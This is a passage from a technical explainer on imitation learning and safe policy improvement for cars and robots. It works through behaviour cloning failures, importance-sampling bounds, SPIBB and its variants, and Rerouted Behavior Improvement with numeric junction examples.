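The favourable case also requires a consistent demonstrator, and a pool of drivers looks more like a demonstrator who chooses at random. For such a demonstrator, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks in general only with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes about four times as many recordings. If every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the episode's length, and in the worst case asking the demonstrator for corrections doesn't help. The part of the bound that shrinks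 slowly depends on how much the advantages of the chosen actions vary. Drivers who differ only in harmless ways add little to it, but a mixture of careful and reckless drivers takes many recordings to copy accurately.

Steering angles and robot movements are continuous, so a clone never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the system naturally damps small disturbances. The result covers clones that are smooth and deterministic and choose each action from the current state alone. Policies that commit to short sequences of actions or have more complicated random outputs can avoid this exponential growth, as can policies trained on sufficiently spread-out demonstrations.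 Having many drivers may therefore help, since together they occupy more positions in the lane and show how to return from each.

### When half go left and half go right

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road. Half the drivers steer 10 degrees to the left and half steer 10 degrees to the right, and all of them get past. A network that predicts a single angle x, trained to minimise the squared error, has an average loss of

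½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100.

The loss is smallest at the angle x = 0, so the clone drives straight into the obstacle. Training on more recordings only makes it learn that angle more precisely.

Here the clone fails to copy the average behaviour, which is to go left half the time, right half the time and never straight on. A policy that can represent several separate peaks of probability, or *modes*, fixes this. It can divide the steering range into intervals and give each a probability, or combine several bell curves. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action in steps, so different noise can lead to different modes.

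A policy with two modes may still switch between them. Suppose the car must choose the same side three times in a row to get past an obstacle, and the recorded state is too coarse to show which way it has begun to turn. If the clone picks left or right independently and with equal probability each time, all three choices agree with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, so it fails three times out of four at something every demonstrator managed. It fails because the driver's plan affected each decision, and the recorded state doesn't show how far the car had already followed that plan. Recording the heading and steering angle precisely enough would solve this, as would choosing a short sequence of actions at once, which the vision-language-action model in *LocoPilot* already does.

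Engineers can also keep the styles apart. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) proposes an algorithm for several experts who balance competing objectives differently. The algorithm finds the states in which two experts took different actions and removes all records of those states from the shared pool. It then trains one clone per expert on the remaining pool and all of that expert's own records, so each clone learns what to do in the disputed states only from its own expert. This requires a record of who was driving. The method also suits experts who disagree for good reasons better than it suits ordinary drivers, whose occasional mistakes would make many states look like disagreements about style.

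### Right action, wrong reason

A clone can predict its demonstrators' actions accurately and still learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light can learn to brake whenever it is on. This predicts most of the recorded braking correctly, but the light is an effect of braking. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't stop. The extra information makes the clone worse, because without the dashboard in its input the network would have had to rely on the road.

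The car's past motion can mislead a clone in the same way. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then sets off. At ten decisions a second, the records contain 300 decisions to stay and one to go. A rule that repeats the previous action gets 300 of the 301 right (99.7%), but a car following it would never set off. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, cite earlier findings that models given the car's motion history do very well in open-loop tests, which compare predictions with recordings, but worse in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions determine what happens next. The driving model they build on therefore receives only the car's current state.

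An exact copy with unlimited data would set off correctly, because it would reproduce even the one decision in 301 to depart. A real network makes some errors, and errors at those moments add very little to its training loss. Doubling the recordings doubles both the waits and the departures, so training favors the shortcut just as much. Changing the mix of recordings can help more than adding to them. Sonmez and colleagues report that Bronstein and others used a predictor of difficulty to select a tenth of a dataset, and that a planner trained on this tenth matched one trained on all the data, with significantly fewer collisions. DAgger also helps, since a demonstrator looking at the clone's stationary car would tell it to go.

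### Reasons the sensors missed

People also act on things that the sensors don't record. For example, 100 approaches to a junction might look identical in the records. The road is clear in 80 of them, but in the other 20 a cyclist is coming from a direction that the driver can see and the sensors can't. The demonstrators go 80 times, wait 20 times and never endanger anyone.

The clone learns to go with probability 0.8, whether or not a cyclist is there. Over the next 100 approaches, it pulls out in front of a cyclist 16 times and waits needlessly 16 times, which makes it more dangerous than any of its demonstrators. Unlimited data would not help, because the recorded frequencies are 80% and 20%. DAgger would not help either, because the demonstrator would say "go" in some cases and "wait" in others, and the clone could not tell them apart.

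Reinforcement learning from the same records could do even worse. All 80 recorded decisions to go ended well, because the drivers only went when the road was clear. Going therefore appears both safe and faster than waiting. A policy trained to maximize those returns would go every time and endanger the cyclist 20 times in 100.

A hidden reason for a demonstrator's action can make the copy perform worse only if it also affects the consequences of that action. If a driver pulls away slowly because she is enjoying the music, the music affects her action but not what happens after it, so the derivation of equal returns still holds.

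Engineers can add a sensor that detects the cyclist, or they can stop demonstrators from using information that the machine won't have. The second is easier in teleoperation. An operator who sees only the robot's camera images can act only on what those images show, whereas one standing in the same room can look around an object that blocks the camera.

### When a copy beats its teachers

A clone can also outperform the people it copies. Suppose that in each situation one action is right, every demonstrator chooses it 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. A clone that samples actions in the recorded proportions is also right 80% of the time, but one that always takes the most common action is right almost every time, given enough demonstrators. With only three demonstrators, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

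Zhang and colleagues (2024) called this effect *transcendence* and demonstrated it in chess. They trained networks on games between players rated below a ceiling, then lowered the *temperature*, which makes a network choose its most probable moves more often. A network trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of roughly 1,500. One trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its data were less varied.

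A clone can also beat the average without deliberate sharpening. When Sarafian and colleagues cloned crowds of Atari players, the clone outscored the average player in two games, matched it in one and fell well below it in another. They attributed the gains to better episodes lasting longer and so supplying more records. That can't be the whole explanation, because an exact copy gives longer episodes the same extra weight and only equals the average.

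Sharpening a clone, so that it always takes the demonstrators' most common action, works only if that action is right in the states that matter, their mistakes are scattered rather than shared, and the recorded state includes what they were responding to. At the junction with the hidden cyclist, the most common action is to go, so the sharpened clone goes every time. Sharpening also removes the guarantee of equal returns, because the policy no longer matches the demonstrators' average behaviour and may reach states they rarely visited.

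Drivers share many errors because they learn from one another, face the same temptations and misjudge the same bends. If 60% of them roll through a particular stop line, a faithful clone does so 60% of the time, and a clone sharpened to always pick the most common action does so every time. If all of them roll through, the records contain no example of stopping for a voting method to select. To distinguish a common mistake from a good habit, a method needs data on how each choice turned out as well as how often drivers made it.

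## How can a policy be proved no worse before it is run?

Recorded outcomes allow a method to improve on its demonstrators, but they can also be misleading. At the junction, 20 recorded turns without a collision made going look better than waiting. Some datasets will always be misleading in this way by chance, and safe policy improvement limits how often they lead to a policy worse than the demonstrators'.

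Let V(π) be the expected return of the new policy π, and V(β) the expected return of the baseline policy β that produced the records. The criterion is

V(π) ≥ V(β) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The engineers choose ζ (zeta), the largest loss in return they will accept, and δ (delta), the largest chance they will accept of exceeding that loss. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the new policy's return is no more than 0.1 below the baseline's.

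### What "provably" rests on

The probability in the criterion is taken over possible datasets. With δ = 0.05, if engineers could collect fresh data 100 times and run the method on each dataset, they would get on average at most five policies that miss the margin. This doesn't mean that 95% of drives will be safe. Nor does it mean that 95% of approved policies are good, because some methods can decline to approve any policy. If 100 companies each ran such a method and 90 got no approval, the expected number of bad policies would still be at most five, but five would be half of the ten approved.

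The proofs also assume that the world matches their mathematical model. In most of them, the recorded state and action must determine the probabilities of what happens next, and these probabilities must not change between recording and deployment. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that their guarantees are only approximate when the model doesn't fit exactly. They mention that advertisers commonly retrain their systems every day because past data stops resembling future data. Roads change more slowly, but a proof based on summer recordings doesn't cover driving on ice. Every theorem in this section also concerns only the return that the designers defined, and a policy can increase that return while colliding more often.

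### Reweighting recorded episodes

Thomas and colleagues estimate the new policy's return without running it. Their method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. An episode with T decisions gets the weight

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T).

Multiplying each recorded return by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of V(π), as long as the baseline has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

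At the junction, the baseline waits with probability 0.8 and the new policy with probability 0.9. For this decision alone, records of waiting get the weight 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and records of going get 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Waiting had an average return of 8 and going had 0, so the estimate is 0.8 × 1.125 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0 = 7.2, which matches the earlier calculation.

The method needs no model of the traffic, because the probabilities of how other road users respond are the same under both policies and cancel out. It can also work with an incomplete state, as long as the demonstrators chose using only what the sensors recorded and β describes those choices correctly. Drivers who react to something the sensors missed, such as the hidden cyclist, break this condition. In that example, each of the 80 safe turns gets the weight 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a policy that always goes. The weighted average over the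 100 approaches then equals the return of a safe turn, and with enough records the policy would pass.

An estimate is not yet a guarantee, so Thomas and colleagues compute a lower bound on the new policy's return, using an inequality from their companion paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and cap each weighted return at some value c. If n capped values have mean m and variance v, the bound is

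m − √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the mean, because no return is negative, so the bound stays valid. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Search one fifth of the episodes for a single candidate policy.
2. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the other four fifths.
3. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

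The separate test data matter because testing two candidates on the same episodes can double the chance of approving a bad one. Repeating the whole procedure also adds risk. If each round has at most a δ chance of accepting a bad policy, the chance of accepting one over k rounds is at most kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound as a correction to the original paper's 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

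The user supplies the required level in step 3. To claim that a policy is "no worse than the demonstrators", engineers would also have to estimate the demonstrators' average return and allow for the error in that estimate.

### Why the weights explode

A ratio of 1.1 at a single decision has little effect, but multiplied over 100 decisions it becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Suppose the demonstrators choose the right action 10 times in 11, independently each time, and the new policy always chooses it. Every right action then has a ratio of 1.1, and every wrong one has a ratio of 0. An episode of 100 decisions counts only if the demonstrator got all of them right, which happens about once in 13,800 episodes. In a dataset of 10,000 episodes, there is a 48% chance that none counts, in which case the new policy's estimated return is zero even though it never makes a mistake.

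At ten decisions a second, these episodes last ten seconds. Even if the new policy earned the maximum return of 1 every time, it would take about 290,000 episodes for the 95% lower bound to rise above zero on average. With 20-second episodes, it would take about four billion, or roughly 2,500 years of driving.

Capping does not help in this example because lowering c shrinks the mean and both deductions in the same proportion. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports a similar problem in experiments, where the older bound was just below zero in all six comparisons. A newer method, which assumes that values change smoothly between similar situations, reached 0.85 on the same relative scale. According to the paper, a tight bound of the older type can require ten million episodes.

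Thomas and colleagues also offer two less cautious bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average varies. In 100,000 simulated trials with heavy-tailed numbers, the cautious bound never failed, although it was allowed to fail 5% of the time. The t-test's failure rate started below 5% and approached it as samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. The researchers call methods with these bounds "semi-safe" because they make a false but reasonable assumption. For a car, that assumption is least reasonable for collisions, where it matters most, because resampling records that contain no collision can't produce one.

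### Unknown action probabilities

The weights divide by β(a|s), so computing them requires knowing it. Thomas and colleagues assume that every episode is labeled with the policy that generated it, which is realistic when the data come from earlier software. But when the data come from human drivers, nobody knows the probability that the driver would have braked.

Engineers can estimate these probabilities from the records, but the errors in the estimates also multiply. If the estimate is 5% too low at each of 100 decisions, the weight is 169 times too large. A policy looks better than it is if its good episodes get oversized weights.

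Pooling drivers can add another error. In the earlier obstacle example, the recorded state doesn't show which side a driver has chosen, so the pooled frequency of steering left is one half at each of the three decisions. The average behaviour therefore gives three lefts in a row a probability of 1/8, although half of the drivers steer left all three times. For a new policy that always steers left, half of the records would get a weight of 8 and the rest 0. If getting past the obstacle earns a return of 1, the estimated return is 4, although the maximum possible return is 1.

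### Keeping the baseline where records are scarce

A method can also use the records to model how the world responds to each action in each state, and then plan with that model instead of reweighting whole episodes. If 30 of the 100 records of an action in a given state led to a particular next state, the model gives that next state a probability of 0.3. Estimates from few records can be badly wrong, so the method has to consider every model that is plausible given the records.

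*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) presents a method for finding the policy whose worst-case improvement over the baseline is largest across these plausible models. The baseline is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement can't be below zero. If the real world is among the plausible models, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the baseline. But finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems.

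Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this search with a simpler rule, known as *SPIBB*. Where the records are too few to judge an action, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline did:

1. Count the visits to every state-action pair.
2. Mark each pair with fewer than N∧ visits as uncertain, where N∧ is a threshold that the engineers choose.
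3. Give every uncertain action the same probability as in the baseline.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated Q-value.
5. Recompute the Q-values for the new policy and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

Suppose the junction has 1,000 records, and drivers waited in 600, crept forward in 380 and went in 20. The estimated Q-values are 8 for waiting, 8.5 for creeping and 10 for going. The estimate for going is high because none of the 20 records ended in a collision. A method that picks the action with the highest estimate would always go. With a threshold of 100, SPIBB leaves the probability of going at 2%, because it has fewer than 100 records, and moves the other 98% to creeping.

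The same rule preserves rare bad habits. If three of the 20 had ended in collisions, SPIBB would still go 2% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. The variant was even safer in their experiments and performed better in most of them, but the guarantee no longer applies. In this example, the variant could drop the action that ended in three collisions, so it would probably be safer than the version with the guarantee.

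The theorem for SPIBB states that the new policy meets the criterion with

ζ = (4Vmax/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − G.

Vmax is the largest possible size of a return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement the estimated model predicts over the baseline. The first term allows for errors in the model. If G is larger than that term, ζ is negative, and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

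Laroche and colleagues stress two advantages of SPIBB over earlier approaches. It does not require enough visits to *every* state-action pair, as an older theorem did, and that theorem would have given only a trivial bound in all their experiments. SPIBB's error term also grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) if Vmax stays fixed, whereas importance sampling can need data that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

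### How many visits does the theorem need?

Consider a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, Vmax = 1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is ln(16,000) + 100 × ln 2 = 9.7 + 69.3 = 79, and 4Vmax/(1 − γ) is 80. For the first term to be 0.1,

80 × √(158/N∧) = 0.1,

which gives N∧ ≈ 101 million visits per state-action pair.

For all 400 pairs, that is about 40 billion decisions, or 1.1 million hours of driving at ten decisions a second. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, could record this in under two weeks, but only if the visits were spread evenly, and drivers almost never take some of the actions the theorem needs data on. Driving also has far more than 100 states. With γ = 0.95, the policy looks ahead only about 20 decisions, or two seconds, and looking ahead a minute would take 900 times as many visits. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 6% to the number of visits.

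Researchers usually set the threshold by hand, at a much lower value. In this example, a threshold of 200 makes the first term 71. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so one policy can be at most 2 worse than another, and a limit of about 71 guarantees nothing. The first term doesn't fall below 2 until each pair has about 250,000 visits.

Most experiments with SPIBB are therefore evidence that the rule works on the problems tested, not applications of the theorem. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and compared the average policy and the worst 1%. One test was a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between 25 squares. Others used randomly generated problems, where SPIBB beat existing algorithms on average performance and safety. The researchers also built a neural-network version for a simulated navigation task. Because continuous situations never repeat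 exactly, this version replaces the visit counts with estimates. A car or robot would also need estimated counts, which the theorem does not cover.

A loss of 0.1 is also far too much for collisions. Suppose the only reward is −1 for a collision, which ends the episode. A margin of 0.1 then permits at least one extra collision in every ten episodes. If human drivers collided once in a million episodes and the engineers would accept at most 10% more, the margin ζ would have to be one ten-millionth. The number of visits grows with 1/ζ², so this would take a trillion times as much data as the example above. The theorem is better suited to frequent failures, such as a robot dropping one object in five, where a margin of 0.1 is a useful limit.

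### When people are the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it has the same difficulty with human demonstrators as importance sampling. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) replace those probabilities with the recorded frequencies in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. Their estimated baseline, β̂, is a clone of the average behaviour made from limited data.

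They split the comparison with the true baseline into two parts:

V(π) − V(β) = [V(π) − V(β̂)] + [V(β̂) − V(β)].

The first bracket compares the new policy with the clone, and the ordinary SPIBB guarantee covers it. The second compares the clone with the people. If a method achieves ζ and δ with a known baseline, the theorem shows that with the clone the loss is at most

ζ + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)) × √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N)),

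with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here Rmax is the largest possible reward for one step, N is the number of recorded episodes, and δ′ is a further error probability that the engineers choose.

In the example with 100 states, a maximum reward of 0.05 corresponds to the maximum return of 1, since 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. With δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 2 × √(1,212/(2N)), which falls to 0.1 at about 242,000 episodes. If the model predicts no improvement, adding this to the 0.1 from SPIBB gives a total margin of 0.2. The failure probability rises from 5% to 15%, but choosing δ = 0.03 and δ′ = 0.01 brings it back to 5% and requires less than 1% more data.

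Estimating the human baseline is therefore much easier than estimating the consequences of every action. But two steps in the proof rest on brief verbal arguments. The first is that the clone can be treated as if it had generated the records, because the records are at least as likely under the clone as under the true baseline. The second is that using the same records to build and check the clone can only reduce the error. A safety assessor would probably want both arguments written out in full.

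The theorem also assumes a single baseline policy and independent episodes. Having many drivers doesn't necessarily break it. If the engineers drew a driver at random for every episode, the episodes would be independent and the expected visits would match those of the average behaviour, as shown in the previous section, so that part of the proof should still work. But real datasets contain many trips by each driver, and those trips may not be independent. If 100 drivers supplied the 242,000 episodes and each drove almost identically every time, the data would hold little more information than 100 independent episodes, and the added term would be 4.9 instead of 0.1. Most drivers vary more than that, but the true figure could still be far from the theorem's.

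In experiments on randomly generated problems and a continuous task, Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB lost little performance when it used an estimated baseline instead of the true one.

### Tighter bounds

Most of the 101 million visits come from the term 2^|S|, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this term by treating each outcome as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car ended up in state 1 and, if not, whether it ended up in state 2. Estimating the answer to one such question takes far fewer records than estimating a whole distribution at once. The questions are used only in the proof, so engineers can run SPIBB unchanged and claim a stronger guarantee.

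With the other numbers as in the example, the visits needed for each state-action pair are:

| Number of states | Original SPIBB theorem | Yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
| 10,000 | 8.9 billion | 34 million |
| 1,000,000 | 890 billion | 45 million |

A refinement by Wienhöft and colleagues lowers the figures somewhat, but for 100 states and δ = 0.1 the guarantee still requires over 10 million visits per pair, which they call "infeasible in practice". In their experiments, they therefore set SPIBB's threshold by hand, calculated the loss it allowed, and used their own bounds to find lower thresholds that allowed the same loss. On a gridworld with 25 states, their best version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed. Two other benchmarks, one with 376 states, showed similar gains.

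Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget, ε. A policy may change any action's probability, but the size of each change is multiplied by the uncertainty of that action's Q-value, and the sum of these products in each state must not exceed ε. With the settings of the 100-state example, the uncertainty for an action with n visits is √(19.4/n), which is about 0.18 for waiting at the junction, 0.23 for creeping and 0.98 for going.

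One of their theorems limits the loss to εVmax/(1 − γ) if the new policy's average advantage over the baseline is nonnegative in every state of the estimated model. For a loss of at most 0.1, ε has to be 0.005. The policy can then shift only 1.2 percentage points of probability from waiting to creeping, or 0.4 from waiting to going. Allowing any change to the policy would take about 3.1 million visits per pair. This is far below the 101 million because the theorem uses only the baseline's Q-values and supports just one round of improvement. Rerouted Behavior Improvement, the subject of the next section, also constrains a single step away from the demonstrators.

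To allow repeated rounds, Nadjahi and colleagues also assume that the states following an action are, on average, not much more uncertain than the action itself. Wienhöft and colleagues, citing later work, write that this assumption rarely holds. It is doubtful for driving, since a rare swerve tends to put the car in positions that are even rarer. The method still did better than SPIBB in the original experiments, in both average performance and safety.

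Knowledge about the world can also replace some data. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the records of actions known to have the same outcome probabilities. For example, if a car were equally likely to skid under hard braking on every wet road, records from all wet roads could contribute to one estimate. They also discard actions that could not be optimal under any possible probabilities. Across five benchmarks with 1,024 repetitions each, these techniques reduced the data needed, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more.

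With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the benchmarks, some policies were worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the allowed ζ. But for Taxi, a simulated game of picking up and delivering passengers, ζ was about 2,895, a limit so wide that staying within it is weak evidence of safety. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 lowered ζ from about 41 to 19 and made the bad results less severe.

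In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) find a set of policies that look nearly optimal on the training data, keep the baseline's choice in situations where those policies disagree, and test the resulting policy on separate data. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method approved a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than two versions of the method by Thomas and colleagues. With 500 or fewer records, testing the policy that looked best worked better.

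The abstention method also helps somewhat when the action probabilities are unknown. It can combine an estimate of those probabilities with an estimate of the outcomes. The resulting error depends on the product of the two estimates' errors, so two moderately accurate estimates can produce a very accurate result. However, the theory covers only single decisions between two actions, and it assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome, so it would fail at the junction with the hidden cyclist.

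### Has anyone certified a car or robot this way?

None of these papers describes a road vehicle or robot with such a certificate. Their experiments use gridworlds, small games, randomly generated problems, simulated control tasks and synthetic data. Thomas and colleagues came closest to practical use with a digital marketing test that used real data from a Fortune 20 company.

A builder could make the numbers manageable by proving the result for a simpler policy. Suppose a learned policy only chooses between waiting, creeping and going, once every few seconds, and a conventional planner carries out the choice. With 10 states, 3 actions and γ = 0.5, so that the policy looks ahead about two choices, the yes-or-no bound needs about 150,000 visits to each state-action pair for a term of 0.1. A fleet could collect that many for common choices. But ten states can't describe a junction in much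 detail, and drivers would be responding to many things that the records leave out. Adding those details to the state makes the assumptions more believable but spreads the same records over more states.

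## How can a policy improve on many people of unequal skill?

The guarantees described so far need more data than most driving or robot projects could collect. *Rerouted Behavior Improvement*, or RBI, is a cheaper method for records of many people whose skill varies. Like SPIBB, it keeps the policy close to what those people did. But it puts a fixed limit on each change instead of counting visits, and it comes without a stated margin or error probability. Sarafian and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and published a revised version in 2020. It has three steps:

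1. Clone the average behaviour β of everyone in the records.
2. For each recorded decision, add up the discounted rewards that followed until the end of the episode. Train a second network to predict this total from the state and the action, which gives an estimate of the Q-values.
3. In each state, move probability from actions with low estimated advantage to actions with high estimated advantage, within set limits.

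Step 3 needs no further training. In whatever state the policy meets, it computes the new probabilities from the outputs of the two networks.

### One value estimate for everyone

Estimating Q-values for each person separately and then averaging them leaves too little data for each estimate. A thousand episodes from 100 people is only ten episodes each, and a network trained on so few would memorise them instead of learning a pattern. Training 100 networks also takes a lot of computation. To combine their estimates, engineers would have to work out how likely each record was to have come from each person, which adds further errors. Even without networks, splitting the records equally among 100 people makes every standard error ten times larger.

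RBI therefore pools the demonstrators' records. With unlimited data, the pooled estimate for an action is an average of the demonstrators' own Q-values, weighted by how many records of that action each supplied. The estimate therefore depends on what the people who chose the action did afterwards. Sarafian and colleagues call it a "pseudo value" because it may not be the value of any single policy.

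Estimating the value of actions from all the drivers' pooled data can rank the actions in the wrong order. Suppose half the drivers are careful and take the left lane before a junction, which loses them 1 point. The other half are careless and take the right lane, which loses them nothing. Both lanes lead to the same turn, where the careful drivers wait for a gap and earn 9 points on average, while the careless ones go at once and earn 3. The pooled estimate is therefore 8 for the left lane and 3 for the right. But a clone of the drivers' average behaviour waits at the turn half the time, whichever lane it took, so it earns 6 there on average. The right lane is therefore better for the clone, at 6 points compared with 5 for the left.

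More recordings would not correct this. If RBI may change each probability by up to half, it takes the left lane 75% of the time instead of 50%, which loses a quarter of a point. Its average still rises from 5.5 to 6.75 because it also waits more often at the turn, but it would have reached 7.25 with the lanes in the right order.

The 2018 paper proves a bound on the gap between a state's pooled value and its true value under the average behaviour. If rewards are at most r in size, the gap is at most 2γr/(1 − γ). Any two policies' values can differ by at most 2r/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the bound excludes only the top 1% of the possible range. The bound is tighter if the pooled values are close to those of some single policy.

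The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In Taxi, a simulated game of delivering passengers, Sarafian and colleagues created policies that acted optimally in some states and partly at random in the others. The pooled and true Q-values ranked actions similarly for any number of policies, and more closely as the number grew. Random mistakes are a favourable case, though, because a policy's early habits don't predict its later skill, unlike in the lane example.

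Engineers could avoid the lane problem by *bootstrapping*, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In the example, both lanes would then get the same 6 points for the turn. But errors in one state's estimate spread to the states before it. Sarafian and colleagues tested a technique in Atari games that partly relies on bootstrapping, and it scored much lower.

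### Why rare actions are dangerous

The records of a state contain few examples of any action that people seldom choose there. If the state has N independent records and the returns after action a have standard deviation σ, the standard error of that action's estimated Q-value is

σ/√(N × β(a|s)).

With 1,000 records and a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 0.2 for an action that people chose 60% of the time, 0.5 at 10% and 1.6 at 1%.

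An error does harm only if the policy acts on it. Sarafian and colleagues show that if the new policy π looks at least as good as β according to the estimates, then

V(π) − V(β) ≥ −Σ ρ(s) × ε(s,a) × (β(a|s) − π(a|s)).

The sum, called the *improvement penalty*, runs over all states and actions. Here ρ(s) is the new policy's discounted number of visits to state s, and ε is the true Q-value minus the estimate. An action with an overestimated value has a negative ε. If the new policy also makes that action more likely, the product is positive and the possible loss grows.

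The typical size of each term depends on the change in probability multiplied by the standard error, which is proportional to

|π(a|s) − β(a|s)|/√β(a|s).

Suppose a method raises the probability of the 1% action to 100%. The change in probability is 0.99 and the standard error is 1.6, so their product is about 1.6. If the method may raise the probability only by half, from 1% to 1.5%, the product is about 0.008, or about 200 times smaller.

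This is the reason for the *reroute constraint*, which limits the ratio of new to old probability:

c_min × β(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max × β(a|s).

An action's term is now proportional to √β(a|s) × |1 − c|, where c is the action's ratio, so rare actions contribute least. An action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero.

A short proof shows why the order of the advantages is enough when that order is correct. Weighted by β, the advantages in a state add up to zero. Suppose the ratio c never falls as the advantage rises, and choose a number k that is at least every ratio for the negative advantages and at most every ratio for the positive ones. Replacing each ratio with k can then only lower the weighted sum, so

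Σ cβA ≥ k × Σ βA = 0.

The new policy therefore has a nonnegative average advantage in every state, which means its return is at least that of β.

When the advantages are estimated, this guarantee no longer holds, and only the control on the size of the errors remains. That control is incomplete because the calculation treats the new policy as fixed, although the same records determine both the policy and the errors. An action with the highest estimate is more likely than most to be overestimated. The limits also apply to each decision separately, so if a dangerous manoeuvre takes ten decisions and each becomes 1.5 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely.

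### Max-Reroute by hand

The algorithm for step 3, *Max-Reroute*, finds the policy with the highest estimated advantage that satisfies the constraint. Here it is for a junction where drivers waited in 60% of the records, went in 30% and crept forward in 10%, with limits of 0.5 and 1.5:

| Action | Frequency | Estimated advantage | Lowest allowed | Highest allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
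| Wait | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Go | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Creep | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The algorithm first gives every action its lowest allowed probability, which uses 0.5 and leaves 0.5. Creeping has the highest advantage, so the algorithm raises its probability by 0.1, to its upper limit. It then adds the remaining 0.4 to waiting, which has the next highest advantage. Going stays at its minimum.

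A *greedy* policy would always creep, since that action has the highest estimate. Another common limit, on *total variation*, caps how much probability can move between actions in a state but does not restrict which action receives it. With a cap of 0.25, the policy moves 0.25 of probability from going to creeping.

The next table compares the three rules when the estimates for waiting and going are exact but the estimate for creeping may be too high. The state has 100 records, ten of which show creeping, and the returns have a standard deviation of 3. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

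| Rule | Wait / go / creep | Estimated gain | Overestimate that cancels the gain | Chance of one that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 24% |
| Total variation | 0.60 / 0.05 / 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Reroute | 0.70 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2% |

Reroute gives up most of the possible gain in exchange for a much smaller chance of making things worse. Sarafian and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a gambling problem with two choices. When the recorded policy mostly made the worse choice, a greedy step was better than an RBI step, because the records contained plenty of evidence about the worse choice. When the recorded policy was already good, the greedy step could make it worse, while the RBI step still improved it. Professional drivers and robot operators are presumably closer to the already good policy.

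The lower limit protects common actions that look bad only by chance, but it also protects bad habits. If 60% of drivers roll through a stop line, a policy with a lower limit of 0.5 still does so at least 30% of the time. The 2018 paper recommends setting the lower limit low if the demonstrators made many mistakes, and high if a large negative reward is possible. Both conditions hold in ordinary driving, so this advice doesn't determine where to set the limit.

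### Scores in Taxi and Atari

In Taxi, reroute scored higher than total variation with small and medium datasets, but lower with large ones. A greedy step always scored poorly. In one version of the test, Sarafian and colleagues gave random values to actions missing from the records, to imitate a neural network's arbitrary guesses. The total-variation policy then scored below the recorded behaviour. Reroute was unaffected because it never takes an action that is missing from the records.

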